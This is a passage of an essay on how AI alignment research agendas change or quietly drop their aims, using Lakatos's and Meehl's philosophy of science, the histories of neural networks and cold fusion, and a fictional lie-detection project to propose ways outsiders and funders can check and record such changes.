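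Ngo later gave a more specific example in *What just happened?*, where he recalls that around 2018 researchers had three main proposals for supervising AI on tasks people can't judge, including amplification and debate. They justified training models on human ratings as a first step towards what would come next. "To a first approximation, this next thing never came," he writes. Research on debate has continued, and the 2025 review lists six outputs on it. But newcomers who encounter training on human ratings as a standard alignment method could easily miss that its early advocates saw it as a first step.

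The word "alignment" makes such shifts harder to see because a researcher can move from one problem to another and still be working on "alignment". The 2024 review quotes Grietzer and Jha, who wanted to retire the word because it covers at least six problems, from preventing an AI takeover to making AI good at the tasks people set it.

### Who turned out to be right

Unless someone declares that an agenda has failed, nobody has to compare the result with what people predicted. Critics who were right get no credit, and supporters have less reason to ask why they were wrong. Ngo discovered one of his own misjudgements when he reread an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of whether to challenge AI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI.

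People who publish their reasoning can unfairly face more criticism than people who don't. Ngo tells much of his history of the field through Paul Christiano, because Christiano published his reasoning in enough detail for someone to criticise it ten years later. Ngo thanks him for this and notes that other people influenced events while leaving less evidence. Dario Amodei, for example, wrote a long document around 2018 arguing that large amounts of computing power would take AI very far, but he never released it, so outsiders can't give him full credit for what he got right or blame him for what he got wrong.

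Credit can also spread too far. Ngo thinks Christiano was right that AI would improve more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted. But Ngo also thinks people then treated this as evidence for OpenAI's research and strategy, which was a different question. A useful record would have to include what each person was right about.

A bad outcome also doesn't prove that somebody chose badly. In an earlier post, *What just happened*, Ngo argued that alignment researchers had meant to advance alignment faster than AI's capabilities and had mostly done the opposite. One reader replied that improving capabilities may have been much easier, so it wasn't clear that a better route had existed.

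### Choosing from old descriptions

Gavin opened the 2023 map by arguing that people can't allocate resources well if they don't know the current allocation. He estimated that OpenAI's Superalignment team had about $100 million in computing power alone, based on the company's promise of 20 per cent. A funder could reasonably have concluded that automated alignment research had plenty of money and looked elsewhere. People familiar with the team later told Fortune that it had received nothing close to that share. The 2024 reviewers still hoped to show funders what others had paid for, though they found it hard. In 2025 they stopped compiling public funding figures.

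Newcomers rely on descriptions like these when choosing what to work on for years. In 2023 the entry on ARC's theory work described training objectives that would encourage AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. By 2024 the purpose was to predict when any model would misbehave, and in 2025 the "current goalpost" was to estimate a network's behaviour at least as accurately as sampling. ARC explained how these aims were connected. Still, a student who trained for two years because of the 2023 description would have found the work rather different on arrival.

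The company Conjecture is harder to follow. In 2023 an estimated 11 staff were working on its "Cognitive Emulation" agenda, an attempt to build limited AI that reasons as people do. The 2025 review listed Conjecture, with the label "Cognitive Software", among organisations that were active but had no known public safety output that year. Only the company's own documents could show whether the aim had changed along with the name.

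Old plans can confuse people for a decade if nobody withdraws them. In the comments on *What just happened*, Wei Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy, a major funder, had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding a small team's attempt to build self-improving AI. Ngo asked for a source. Wei Dai cited a plan from about 2013 and what a former employee had told him, and said he could find "no clear retraction" until much later. He added that by 2016 MIRI was already moving towards AI for more limited tasks. Another reader doubted the claim because Yudkowsky had said in an interview that he did his crying in 2015. A dated statement from MIRI at the time might have prevented the argument.

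### The case for carrying on

Continuing under a new name can preserve a team that works well together and would be hard to rebuild. Such a team can start on a new problem within weeks, using tools and skills it has spent years developing. If it disbands, its members may never work together again.

Some research can continue after its agenda is declared over. When the 2024 reviewers put MIRI's agent foundations work in the Graveyard, they noted that some of the researchers were continuing elsewhere. The 2025 review had an active entry for agent foundations with ten outputs. It also quoted Abram Demski, one of the researchers in that entry, who felt that he and his colleagues had arrived at a "shared space" that spring after years of drifting apart. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that researchers can need a long time to find out whether their ideas fit together.

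Funders can also judge an agenda a failure too early. Anthropic's work on overseeing a model's written reasoning seemed inactive in 2024, yet by 2025 many researchers were working on the idea. In the example of 20 agendas, suppose 2 of the 5 eventual successes had first stalled for a year. A funder who closed every stalled agenda would save money on the failures but lose those 2 successes, and the true success rate would fall from 25 to 15 per cent.

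These are good reasons to keep a team together and to be slow to call an idea dead, but not to stop mentioning the original aim. The fictional lie-detection group could keep its staff and probes and announce that it had suspended the test on 1,000 planted lies until it had something better to try. Developers would then know not to wait for the detector, and the group would not have to admit defeat.

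## What tests does the philosophy of science offer?

It can be reasonable to continue a stalled agenda or give it a new aim, but philosophers of science have long argued about when it stops being reasonable. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed one of the best-known tests. He wanted to distinguish whether researchers in a programme were learning from its failures or only explaining them away.

### The hard core and the protective belt

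Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, judged whole programmes instead of single theories. Every programme has a hard core, a few central claims that its researchers refuse to give up. In Newton's physics these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. A protective belt of other assumptions, which researchers may change, surrounds the core. A programme also has a positive heuristic, a plan for which problems to tackle next.

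Suppose a planet isn't where Newton's laws predict it should be. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravity, checks whether the atmosphere has bent the planet's light, and may suggest that an unknown planet is pulling on it. Logic permits this because the failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong, which is known as the Duhem problem. Lakatos thought it was often sensible too, because every programme has unexplained results from the start. Newton's theory, for example, could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it.

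The hard core of the fictional lie-detection agenda is the claim that models share an internal sign of lying. Its belt includes the assumptions about the probes and the training examples. When the probes caught only 600 of the 1,000 planted lies in unfamiliar models, the group could change these assumptions and keep the core claim.

It isn't always clear which claims belong to a research programme's core. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, notes that Lakatos thought people could identify the core only with hindsight, and asks for clear rules to prevent arbitrary choices. Lakatos argued that historians should include electron spin in Niels Bohr's 1913 programme because it fitted the original outline, although Bohr may not have thought of it.

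That freedom is more dangerous when a group is defending its own record, since it can decide afterwards which of its claims were central. ARIA could say its mission was unchanged because it had redefined the mission as the part it kept. A group's earliest dated statement is a more reliable guide to its core.

### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos called a change to the protective belt progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions hold. He called it degenerating if it only accommodates unfavorable results after they are known.

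The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives Halley's comet as one of Lakatos's main examples of progress. Edmond Halley observed part of the comet's path and used Newton's theory to calculate when it would return. It came back as he had predicted, at the end of 1758, about 76 years after he had observed it.

Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia instead, they explained the failed prediction afterwards. Lakatos was not a neutral judge. He had been a Stalinist in Hungary before the regime imprisoned him, and he later wanted a test that Soviet Marxism would fail.

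He also distinguished three ways in which a repair can be a poor one, and the lie-detection group could make any of these mistakes:

| What is wrong with the repair | What the group might do |
|---|---|
| It predicts nothing new | Decide that the 400 statements its probes missed were "role play" and not lies |
| It predicts something new, but the prediction fails | Blame narrow training examples, retrain on wider ones, and catch 610 lies instead of the expected 950 |
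| Its predictions hold, but it doesn't follow from the programme's own ideas | Add a list of suspicious phrases, which catches another 300 lies |

A developer would find the list of phrases useful, because the detector now catches 900 lies. But the list isn't evidence that models share an internal sign of lying, and it will fail on a model that avoids those phrases. So whether this repair counts as progress depends on whether the developer wants a tool for today's models or a reason to trust it on later ones.

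### A test without a deadline

Lakatos didn't say how long a programme could degenerate before researchers should give it up. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's standards had practical force only with a time limit, because apparent degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance. Without a limit, a programme's defenders can always ask for more time, so the test can never show that researchers should abandon it.

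Lakatos replied in his 1971 essay "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" that a person may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even after that. But he added, "What one must not do is to deny its poor public record." He thought it was rational to take a risk, but not to deceive oneself about its size.

By this standard, the fictional group could work on its probes for another ten years, as long as it acknowledged the score of 600. Read narrowly, the rule would also let a group stop mentioning its old test, since it would not be denying anything. But Lakatos also wanted the scores of rival programmes "recorded and publicly displayed at all times", which a group that stayed silent about its test would fail to do.

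His reply was less permissive than it seems. He added that people would mostly have to continue a degenerating programme in private, because journals should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse to fund them. He accepted that these decisions require judgement and should be open to appeal, but a programme without money or publications has little chance of recovering.

This leaves Lakatos with a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If funders act on his test, they may kill programmes that would have recovered. If nobody acts on it, he can condemn programmes but has no way to stop them. Lakatos threatened in letters to demolish Feyerabend, but the surviving letters contain no answer to the argument, and the encyclopedia treats the problem as still open.

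Funders who followed the test could have made a serious mistake in at least one case. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, assessed two research programmes on why groups of people differ in average IQ, one looking for environmental causes and the other for hereditary causes. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with the hereditary one. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large rises in IQ from one generation to the next, which put the environmental programme ahead. Genetic differences could not explain the rises, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers.

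Flynn's discovery shows that a programme's poor record is an unreliable guide to its future, though it doesn't show that Urbach misread the record as it stood in 1974.

### Theories that nobody refutes

Many programmes end without a verdict. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, described this pattern in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as the study of personality. Psychologists become enthusiastic about a new theory and apply it to many subjects. They get disappointing results, some of which nobody can reproduce, and make excuses for them. Finally, they "just sort of lose interest in the thing".

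The American psychologist Paul Meehl recalled that when he was a student, around 1940, nearly every issue of a psychology journal had an article on "level of aspiration", roughly what people demand or expect of themselves. Psychologists hoped it would explain everything from mental illness to politics. By the 1970s, textbooks gave it a couple of sentences or left it out. Nobody had shown it to be wrong, and Meehl thought it probably had some merit.

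His more recent example was the "risky shift", the theory that groups take more risks than individuals. A reviewer who read 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that they cast serious doubt on the theory they were trying to explain. After ten years of research, psychologists still didn't know how the risks taken by real groups compared with those taken by individuals.

Research can fade like this even if nobody renames it or means to hide a failure. Meehl partly blamed weak predictions. A psychological theory often predicts only that one group will score higher than another, which is easy to get right because almost everything in psychology is at least slightly related to everything else. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl reported that men and women differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire, although fewer than 10 per cent of the items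 had been chosen with sex differences in mind. If nearly every pair of groups differs, a worthless theory that predicts only which group will score higher will be right about half the time.

Collecting more data makes such a theory even easier to confirm. In physics, where theories predict particular numbers, more data makes it easier to find an error.

The goal "find useful signals of deception" has the same weakness as psychology's vague predictions. Suppose a detector flags 52 per cent of lies and 48 per cent of honest answers. With 100 of each, the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 of each, it is more than five times the standard error, so the researchers could truthfully report a statistically significant signal from an almost useless detector. If the goal were to catch every lie, the larger test would make the failure more obvious.

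### When a theory has earned a defence

Meehl agreed with Lakatos that researchers may defend a theory after a failed prediction, but only if the theory already has "money in the bank". A theory earns this credit by predicting things that would be very surprising if it were false. A forecaster who correctly predicts rain at some point next April earns almost none. One who correctly names the five rainy days earns more, and one who also gets the amount for each day right earns a great deal. Even a near miss counts in a theory's favour if the prediction was precise enough.

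Meehl suggested a way to put numbers on this, which Nalborczyk explains in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*:

score = (1 − error / range) × (1 − tolerance / range)

The range covers every result that seemed plausible beforehand. The tolerance is the part of that range the theory allows, and the error is the distance between the actual result and the nearest allowed value.

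Suppose the lie-detection group could plausibly have caught anything from 0 to 1,000 lies. It predicted 1,000 and caught 600. The error is 400 out of a possible 1,000 and the tolerance is 0, so the score is 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. If the group had predicted only that it would catch at least 500, the error would be 0 and the tolerance 500, so the score would be 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The bold prediction scores higher on this measure even though it failed badly and the vague one would have succeeded.

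The scores also depend heavily on the range. If even a crude detector would catch 500 lies, the plausible range is only 500 to 1,000, and the scores fall to 0.2 for the bold prediction and 0 for the vague one. Before giving anyone credit, outsiders therefore need to know how well simpler methods do.

A score of 0.6 might justify more research into whether models share an internal sign of lying, but it would not reassure a developer who needed to catch every lie. Meehl was interested in theories that explain something. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he wrote that most of his criticisms did not apply to purely technological claims, such as the claim that a particular sign in a psychological test predicts suicide. People can check a claim like that without knowing why it is true.

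The claim that these probes catch lies in this model is also technological. But nobody can directly test the claim that they will catch lies in models that haven't been built yet. For that claim, the group needs a good theory of why the probes work, and so it needs the kind of credit Meehl described.

### Adapting the test to methods

Many alignment agendas aim to build a method rather than predict a fact, so Lakatos's test of new predictions has to be adapted. An outsider can instead ask whether the new version of an agenda succeeds at something the old one could not, and whether the researchers said in advance that it would.

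If the fictional group renames its probes "honesty monitoring" and still catches 600 lies, it fails the test because it has achieved nothing new. It makes progress if it instead announces a new kind of probe, predicts that the probe will catch at least 900 of the lies in unfamiliar models, and catches 920, even though it hasn't reached its original aim of catching them all.

The second question is meant to stop researchers from trying many things and then presenting whichever worked as the goal, but an announcement isn't the only safeguard against this. Lakatos originally counted only previously unknown facts as new. By that standard, Einstein's general theory of relativity got no credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about it for more than 50 years. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed that a known fact should also count if the researchers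 had not designed the programme to explain it. Likewise, a method deserves credit for passing a test that its developers could not see or tune it for, even if they never predicted the result.

A third question is whether a programme solves only problems of its own making, which was Lakatos's complaint about the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still. He and his followers solved some of them, so the programme looked busy and successful, but Lakatos thought it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He didn't mind a programme solving a different problem from the one it started with, as long as the new problem was at least as interesting.

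So an outsider should also ask whether a success matters to anyone outside the agenda. ARC's successive aims are hard to judge by this test, because beating random sampling on an untrained network is useful mainly as a step towards something else.

None of these questions helps much with a young agenda, because one that will work in five years may have achieved nothing so far, just like one that never will. It is too early to tell them apart.

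### Neural networks become "deep learning"

Neural networks are the best-known example of an unpopular programme that recovered. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons could not do some easy tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Networks with an extra layer could do this, but nobody had a good general way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that research on these multilayer networks would be unproductive, and interest in neural networks declined.

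In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train the extra layers. Their networks learned tasks that simple perceptrons could not, which prominent critics had not expected. The core idea, that networks of simple units could learn from examples, had not changed. The result was progress under both Lakatos's test and the adapted one. In the 1990s banks used networks developed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues to read handwritten cheques, so the programme also had some record of success.

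It became unpopular again anyway, and by about 2000 many researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, which were easier to train and often worked as well. The name "deep learning" caught on after 2006, when Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 1.25 per cent of the images, compared with 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine. At that point, it would have been reasonable to dismiss "deep learning" as a new name for an old idea.

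The clearest success came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in a yearly contest to identify objects in photographs. Each entry was allowed five guesses per picture. Their network was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The organisers had chosen the test and kept the answers secret, so the team couldn't pick a flattering target afterwards.

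The winning network succeeded largely because of a design descended from LeCun's, backpropagation, a much larger set of images and faster chips. It did not use the layer-by-layer training that had made the name "deep learning" popular. The method had changed while the name stayed the same, so someone who tracked only the name would have missed this.

By Lakatos's test, neural network research would have rated poor in 1975, good in 1990, mixed in 2005 and excellent in 2013. A funder who stopped all support at one of the low points would have made a serious mistake. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research avoided this by backing a small programme under Hinton from 2004, when the field was unfashionable. Modest grants to a few groups are a sensible answer to Feyerabend's objection, because they keep a recovery possible without committing much money.

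But people remember neural networks because they succeeded. The example shows that an unpopular programme can recover, but it provides very little evidence about how often that happens.

### Cold fusion becomes "low-energy nuclear reactions"

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The experiment gave off more heat than they thought chemistry could explain.

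Physicists were doubtful, partly because ordinary deuterium fusion would release roughly a trillion neutrons per second for each watt of heat, and nobody found anything close to that. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the heat and failed. The US Department of Energy reviewed the work in 1989 and 2004 and found no convincing evidence of a nuclear reaction either time.

Some researchers carried on, often calling the subject "low-energy nuclear reactions". They kept the core claim that something nuclear was happening in the metal, and changed the protective belt. Some argued that the reaction produced helium instead of neutrons, others that it began only when the palladium had absorbed an unusually large amount of deuterium. Lakatos would not have objected to such repairs in principle. The second repair predicted that palladium containing enough deuterium should reliably produce heat. But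 the researchers never established a recipe that independent laboratories could follow to reproduce the result.

From 2015 Google spent around $10 million on a new search for cold fusion by about 30 researchers. Curtis Berlinguette and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it. They had also found it very difficult to get as much deuterium into palladium as supporters considered necessary, so they could not rule out an effect under those conditions. Their paper is a good example of reporting a poor record without claiming more than the experiments showed.

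In 2023 the US government agency ARPA-E announced $10 million for eight projects on low-energy nuclear reactions. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that it had fired deuterium into a palladium target, and that using electricity to load extra deuterium into the metal raised the rate of fusion by about 15 per cent. The group detected the neutrons that ordinary fusion should produce.

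The experiment succeeded, but at a different task. Fast-moving deuterium was already causing fusion in the target, and the extra loading only increased the rate. The device also used far more energy than it produced. It would be misleading to present the experiment as a vindication of Fleischmann and Pons, because it doesn't show that they had seen fusion in 1989. By the standard Lakatos applied to Carnap, the change of problem could still be worthwhile.

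The renamed programme fails the adapted test when judged by its original aim. More than 35 years after the press conference, it has not produced the reliable source of nuclear heat that Fleischmann and Pons seemed to promise. On Lakatos's view, people may still study it if they admit this failure.

### What a new name shows

Neural networks and cold fusion both got new names after years of disappointment, and only neural networks went on to succeed. How much a new name should change an outsider's opinion of a stalled programme depends on how often programmes that later recover take new names, compared with those that don't recover. Nobody has measured these rates, but suppose they are 30 per cent for programmes that recover and 60 per cent for those that don't. An outsider who gave a programme an even chance of recovery should then lower that to one in three after learning of its new name.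 If the two rates were equal, the new name should make no difference.

The wording of a new name can be a slightly better clue. "Cold fusion" refers to one particular process, while "low-energy nuclear reactions" could cover several, so fewer results would count against it. "Deep learning" is more specific than "neural networks" because it suggests that having many layers matters, which researchers can test by removing some. But people also choose names because they sound good or attract money. A new name is a reason to look up the original aim, but it isn't evidence by itself of whether the researchers reached that aim, replaced it or gave it up.

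## How can an outsider check a particular agenda?

Someone deciding whether to fund, join or rely on an agenda can learn a lot by comparing the agenda's own documents. Goldacre's team took one to seven hours to check each medical trial. Alignment agendas usually have messier records, but one person can still check an agenda in a few days at most.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Find the earliest dated public statement of the agenda, and the latest one.
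2. Copy out the aim, the success criterion, the deadline and the theory of change from each, in the researchers' own words. Leave a blank where they gave none.
3. Mark each original item as met, kept, weakened or dropped, and note any reason the researchers gave.
4. Check whether anyone else has documented that reason, and whether it would still have mattered if the work had gone well.
5. Send the result to the people involved and ask what is missing, before drawing a conclusion.

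The earliest statement can be hard to find even when a group tries to link to it. Ammann links to the "original programme thesis" for Safeguarded AI, but the file is version 1.1, and ARIA published version 1.0 in February 2024. Dalrymple listed the main changes on the first page, and they mostly concern the order of the funding calls. When a group revises a page without such a list, a reader may mistake an already reduced aim for the original one. The Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages, sometimes has the older version.

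It also helps to read more than one recent page. ARIA notes on its funding page that the machine-learning area "has been cancelled". On the programme's main page, it introduces the new thesis by describing a "sharper focus" and an expansion of the tools. Both descriptions are fair, but someone who read only the main page would not know that an £18 million area had been cancelled.

For the second step, Dalrymple's thesis is unusually easy to use, because he named a sceptical claim that each technical area was supposed to disprove. The machine-learning area, for example, was meant to challenge the claim that AI with proven safety limits could never compete economically. An outsider can ask whether anyone tested that. He also put numbers on the theory of change. Most agendas are much less specific, and filling the gaps with what the researchers probably meant would hold them to promises they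 never made.

Whether an item counts as "weakened" can be subjective without a test. One test is to imagine a result that would satisfy the new version of the item but not the old one. Catching 600 of 1,000 lies would satisfy "find useful signals of deception" but not "detect any deception", so the fictional lie-detection group weakened its aim. An item that the latest statement neither repeats nor withdraws is best marked "not mentioned", since the researchers may still be working towards it.

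The fourth step applies two tests to a reason because a true reason can still explain very little. Suppose the fictional group writes that it stopped testing for all lies because its funder had become more interested in monitoring. Anyone can confirm this from the funder's calls for proposals. But if the probes had caught all 1,000 lies, the group would hardly have dropped the test, and the funder would probably have been delighted with the monitor. ARIA's main reason is stronger because Ammann supports it with links to measurements by two outside organisations, METR and Epoch AI, and because general-purpose models would have been catching up with ARIA's specialist team however good that team was.

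People's answers in the fifth step need checking too, as the Danish researchers' mistaken replies to Chan's team showed. "Did you ever run the original test, and what was the score?" is a better question than "Did you change your aim?", and documents are better evidence than people's memories. But asking does catch mistakes. One researcher who had been in the 2023 map found that he was missing from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. He was still working on the same agenda and had just posted a review of his year and his plans for the next, and the reviewers put him back.

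### The five alignment cases side by side

The table applies the first four steps to the alignment agendas described earlier. "None" means that the researchers never published the item.

| Agenda and period | Aim | Success criterion | Deadline | Theory of change | Reason given? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's new research directions, 2018–2020 | Dropped as main work | None | None | Dropped | Yes, but the evidence is private | Declared retreat |
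| Safeguarded AI, 2024–2026 | Weakened | Weakened | Kept (end of programme) | Dropped | Yes, one well supported and one barely explained | Declared; part evolution, part retreat |
| DeepMind's interpretability work, to 2025 | Dropped | None agreed | None | Weakened | Yes, with published experiments | Declared; partly a retreat |
| OpenAI's superalignment goal, 2023–2026 | Weakened | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mostly kept | None found | Quiet; retreat not shown |
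| Amplification to heuristic arguments, 2018–2026 | Kept | Weakened to an intermediate test | None | Weakened to a backup | Yes from ARC, not found for Ought's test | Probably evolution; quiet about Ought's test |

Three of the five agendas never had a deadline, and two never had an agreed success criterion. Nobody can show that an agenda missed a target that was never set, so the table makes vague agendas look better than precise ones. Safeguarded AI has the most visible changes partly because its first director wrote down the most.

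No item in the table is marked as met, but these agendas were chosen because they changed course. A table of randomly chosen agendas would look different.

Some marks are debatable. A reader who thinks Safeguarded AI was always mainly about the toolkit would mark its aim as kept, while one who thinks it was about gatekeepers would mark it as dropped. "Weakened" is a compromise between the two. Quoting both statements beside the mark gives other people what they need to dispute it.

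### How much does silence count?

Suppose an outsider finds that a group has changed course and no longer mentions its old aim, and wants to estimate how likely it is that the group has retreated. The figures in this example are invented because nobody has counted such cases among alignment agendas.

In a hypothetical set of 200 changes of course, 100 are retreats and 100 are evolutions. The old aim goes unmentioned in 80 of the retreats and 40 of the evolutions. Retreats therefore make up 80 of the 120 silent changes, so silence raises the probability of a retreat from 50 per cent to only 67 per cent. Anyone who inferred a retreat from silence alone would be wrong in one case out of three.

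An outsider can be more confident that an agenda is a retreat if the group is silent and has also weakened its success criterion. Suppose that 70 per cent of retreats and 20 per cent of evolutions weaken the criterion, whether or not the group is silent. Then 56 of the 80 silent retreats and 8 of the 40 silent evolutions show both signs, so an agenda with both signs has a 56 in 64, or 88 per cent, chance of being a retreat.

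The two signs are probably related, since a group that has adopted an easier criterion has a reason not to mention the old one. In the extreme case, every group that weakens its criterion also stops mentioning the old one. Both signs then appear in 70 retreats and 20 evolutions, so the probability of a retreat is 78 per cent. An outsider who treats the signs as independent will be too confident.

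Three other things can change the answer:

- **The search.** If the outsider overlooks half of the statements that exist, 90 retreats and 70 evolutions will look silent. Silence then raises the probability of a retreat from 50 per cent to just 56 per cent.
- **The starting point.** If only one change in five is a retreat, silence alone gives 33 per cent, and both signs together give 64 per cent if they are independent.
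- **A statement.** In the original example, finding that the group does still discuss its old aim lowers the probability of a retreat to 25 per cent.

The effect of a poor search is the most useful of these to consider, because the thoroughness of the search is the only factor the outsider controls. Spending another hour looking for a forgotten blog post may help more than arguing further about what its absence means.

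### Where the check can go wrong

Some of the relevant work is private. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many small AI safety projects, publishes reports on its grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for no public report. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, counted 13 such requests over the next 11 months, and another 25 grantees who wanted to be anonymous. These grantees may have had good reasons, but if one of their projects changed its aim, an outsider would have trouble finding a statement of the original aim, let alone the new one.

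Web pages also disappear. A reader of the 2024 review noticed that a critique listed under one agenda no longer opened, apparently because its author had deleted it, and suggested removing the entry. Keeping the title and date and marking the page as deleted would be better, because later readers would still know that someone had objected.

Hindsight is harder to guard against. In version 1.1 of his thesis, Dalrymple wrote that ARIA was still developing its thinking on the structure of the machine-learning area and might change it. This was an ordinary caveat for a new programme, but it can look like an early sign of trouble to a reader who knows that ARIA later cancelled the area. One precaution is to fill in the first column of the comparison before opening any later document, or to give the early document to someone who doesn't know the outcome.

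Only statements that the researchers presented as aims belong in the comparison, because a hostile reader can present a passing idea as a broken promise. In ARIA's interview of November 2025, Dalrymple suggested that a formally verified firewall might be the programme's first proof of what its tools could do. Ammann's thesis, published six months later, makes cybersecurity the first focus but doesn't single out a firewall. A critic could call that a second dropped target within a year, but Dalrymple had called the firewall his "current leading hypothesis", which is how people describe something they expect to revise.

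A sympathetic reader can make the opposite mistake and accept an aim as broad as making AI go well.

### Keeping old versions

The easiest improvement would be for groups to number and date their agenda documents, keep the old ones online and list what changed, which takes a few lines per revision. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, did this even for a minor document, a list of answers to applicants titled *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A table at the front gives two version numbers, their dates and the reason for the second version.

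Medical registries keep such records, and their old versions let Holst's team find changes it would otherwise have missed. But hardly any of the researchers declared their changes in the papers, and saved versions help only the minority of readers who check them.

A good agenda document would also record the assumptions that, if wrong, might change the plan. Ammann ends hers with a list of open questions, including whether developers can keep advanced AI models reasonably steerable through 2030 and whether to open another call for applications in 2027. If ARIA changes direction again, outsiders can check whether the reason was on the list.

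The main drawback of a precise public record is that it makes a group easier to criticise than a rival that wrote nothing down, as the table of five cases shows. Groups may respond by writing vaguer documents. A funder could prevent this by requiring the same kind of record from everyone it supports. ARIA keeps such a record for its own programme, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* does not ask applicants to publish or maintain one.

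### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping condition is easy to write but can be hard to obey, because researchers have to choose it when they know least about the problem and may make it too strict. One remedy is to make stopping the default and let the group continue if it publicly explains why the condition was wrong. Congress does roughly this with weapons programmes that have a critical cost breach.

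The evidence that this would work for alignment research is mostly indirect. Dye's model implies that a deadline makes silence harder to excuse, and DeepMind's interpretability team recommends time limits for exploratory work, but neither shows that groups with stopping conditions abandon bad ideas sooner. To find out, someone would have to compare such groups with similar ones that had no stopping conditions.

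The Alignment Project comes fairly close to having such conditions. AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with partners including ARIA, Anthropic and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first group of grantees has 60 projects and total funding has reached £27 million. The fund normally pays grantees monthly for work already done, and only after they report on agreed milestones, so someone will quickly notice if a project stops reaching them. Small groups also have to cover their own costs for a month or more, although the fund will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

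If grantees can't finish a project, they must tell the fund as soon as possible. After a formal review, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back "unless valid reasons are provided", as AISI puts it. This procedure deals with failure but doesn't set a condition for it in advance, and it could discourage people from reporting it. A group that admits in its fifth month that its idea doesn't work risks having to repay money, which it might avoid by quietly delivering something easier. The fund could remove much of this risk by stating that a well-documented negative result is a valid reason.

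### Final reports that people can read

The Alignment Project also requires a final report on findings, deliverables and outcomes, which its staff compare with what the grantee agreed to produce. An outsider would want to make nearly the same comparison, but the guidance doesn't commit the fund to publishing the reports or its assessments. AISI told applicants that it would probably settle the rules on publishing research case by case. AISI's separate Challenge Fund has similar obligations, including regular meetings and updates to AISI against financial and other measures.

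Publishing one page per project would take little extra work, because the grantees have to write reports anyway and AISI supplies a template. The page could give the original aim, the result and the reason for any difference. Pages for all 60 projects would form a useful record of alignment aims and their outcomes, including failures. Some details might have to stay private for security or commercial reasons, but the aim and whether the project reached it rarely would.

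These reports would still miss some changes of direction. AISI recommends 4 to 6 months for the projects it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the fund as a whole, while the agendas in the table changed over two to eight years. A group could complete three projects in a row, each with a slightly smaller aim than the last, and receive three good reports. Acceptable deliverables include papers, code and prototypes, so a grantee can deliver everything it promised without getting closer to the wider agenda's aim. A question about that aim in the final report would help, but there may not be another chance to add one soon, since AISI's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

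Grantees sometimes report a change of direction frankly if a funder asks. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one team describes working on a statistical method for complex trials. The team made the method roughly ten million times more efficient to compute and showed it to American and European medicines regulators, who encouraged its use as a supplementary analysis. After OpenAI released GPT-4, the team decided that powerful AI might arrive sooner than it had thought, switched to AI safety and took the name Confirm Labs.

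That short account covers the old aim, how far the work had got, why the team left it and the new name. Readers can see that the team left a project that was making progress, which they couldn't tell from the name "Confirm Labs" alone. But the team wrote the account itself, and grantees with more embarrassing stories can write less or not reply.

### A list of agendas that have ended

A maintained list would spare each outsider from repeating the same search. The yearly reviews suggest how much work it would take. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, or around 140 hours for 70 agendas. They also collected some 3,300 links and, according to *Methodology*, asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for the work, which cost little compared with funding even one agenda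 that has already failed under another name.

The comments show that researchers will correct a public list for free, but that their corrections can be lost if nobody tracks them. One reader of the 2024 review pointed out that a paper listed as a critique of guaranteed safe AI was actually a summary of it. He was copying his own comment from the year before, and the mistake was still in the new edition. Another reader suggested keeping the list on GitHub, where anyone can propose an edit and see the full history. The 2025 reviewers put their data and code there, and one of them wrote that they were considering updating the review continuously.

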